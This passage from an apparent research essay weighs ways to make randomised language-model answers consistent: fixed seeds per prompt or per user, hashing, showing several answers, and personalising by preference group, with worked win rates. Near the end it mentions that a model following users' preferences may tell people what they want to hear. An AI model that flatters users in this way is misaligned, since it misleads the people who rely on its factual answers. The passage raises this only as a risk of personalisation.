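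By analogy, using a fixed random seed for each prompt should preserve the equilibrium's average win rate over many different prompts. It doesn't preserve the guarantee on each prompt, because everyone who sends that prompt gets the same randomly chosen answer. On a prompt like the example, that answer wins 34% of the time on average against the response that beats it, which is worse than the 40% for "always A".

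Hashing also fails when people reword their prompts. Cotter and colleagues point out that a spammer could defeat a hashed filter by changing the spaces in a message. A customer could likewise rephrase a refund request until the answer was yes. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (Wu, Chen and Liu, 2022) proves that hashing can treat similar inputs almost as inconsistently as tossing a separate coin for each.

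One solution is to use the same random number for every input. Two inputs with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.52 then get different answers only if the number falls between them, which happens 2% of the time. But the answers to all inputs depend on one draw, so the overall rates can end up far from the original ones. Wu, Chen and Liu also analyse a compromise, a kind of hashing that usually gives similar inputs the same number.

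None of these studies applied the idea to language models. It would be easiest to apply with an explicit list of responses, like that of Hosseini and colleagues. The operator could assign each question a number between 0 and 1 and use it for every prompt that asks that question, giving response A if the number is below 0.4, B if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and C if it is higher. Reusing a seed while sampling token by token would be less reliable, because a small change in the prompt's wording can alter an early token and everything after it.

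### One seed per user

The operator could instead assign each user a fixed random number. A user who asked the same question again would get the same answer, even in a new conversation, and agents working for that user could share the number to make matching choices. Across many users, A, B and C would still appear 40%, 20% and 40% of the time. If the numbers are independent of people's preferences, a randomly chosen user is still at least 50% likely to prefer the policy's answer to any single alternative.

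Fixing one random number for each user does not address the complaint that two people in the same position get different treatment, and may make it worse by making an unlucky draw permanent. Someone whose number is 0.5 would get response B on every similar question. Drawing a separate number for each user and topic would prevent one draw from affecting a user's answers on every topic, but the operator would have to decide which prompts share a topic. These conclusions follow from how the seeds work, as the classifier studies don't test seeds for individual users.

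### Showing several answers

The dilemma exists partly because the preference game allows only one answer. Suppose the model always shows both A and C, and each person uses whichever they prefer. Against B, this pair wins with everyone except the 30% who rank B first. It wins 70% of the time against C and 80% against A, counting each tie as half a win. This deterministic pair therefore has a worst-case win rate of 70%, while a policy that shows only one answer can guarantee at most 50%.

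The calculation assumes that people recognise the better answer and don't mind reading both. To account for the effort of reading, the judge would have to compare whole lists. "A and C" would then be just another response in a new preference game, and it would not be guaranteed to beat all the others.

When the user wants advice, showing several answers addresses every complaint about inconsistency and also tells the user that opinion is divided. Chawla and colleagues point out that a user normally receives only one sampled response, which hides how much the others might differ. But an airline can't both grant and refuse a customer's refund, and an agent mid-task has to act on one choice. There is also little evidence from users. The earlier study that showed people ten responses had five participants answering a factual question, so it doesn't show how people handle conflicting recommendations.

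### Using the person's own preferences

If the model knew which group a person belonged to, it could give A to the first group, B to the second and C to the third. Each group has a consistent ranking, so its favourite is a Condorcet winner within the group and the equilibrium for that group is deterministic. The guarantee of being preferred at least half the time then holds within each group, which is stronger than a guarantee for the population as a whole. This policy would beat any single answer given to everyone at least 80% of the time.

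The system doesn't need to be very accurate to improve on the lottery. Suppose it identifies a person's group correctly with probability $q$ and divides its mistakes evenly between the other two. Its win rate against "always A", the strongest single-answer opponent, is then $0.3 + 0.5q$. This exceeds 50% when $q$ is above 40%, and reaches 70% when $q$ is 80%.

Personalisation answers the complaint that a user who asks twice may get different answers, as long as the system's picture of that user stays the same. It also gives a reason for treating two people differently, which a random draw can't do. Their differing preferences are a good reason to vary the tone of a letter or a holiday plan, but a bad reason to vary a refund, which should depend on the airline's rules. They are also a bad reason to vary answers to factual questions, because a model that follows the user's preferences may tell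 people what they want to hear.

This point also rests mostly on reasoning. The mixture of rankings that Chawla and colleagues fit to pooled comparisons could indicate what the groups are, but assigning a person to a group requires seeing some of that person's own choices. Pásztor and colleagues leave learning a user's preferences during a conversation to future work.
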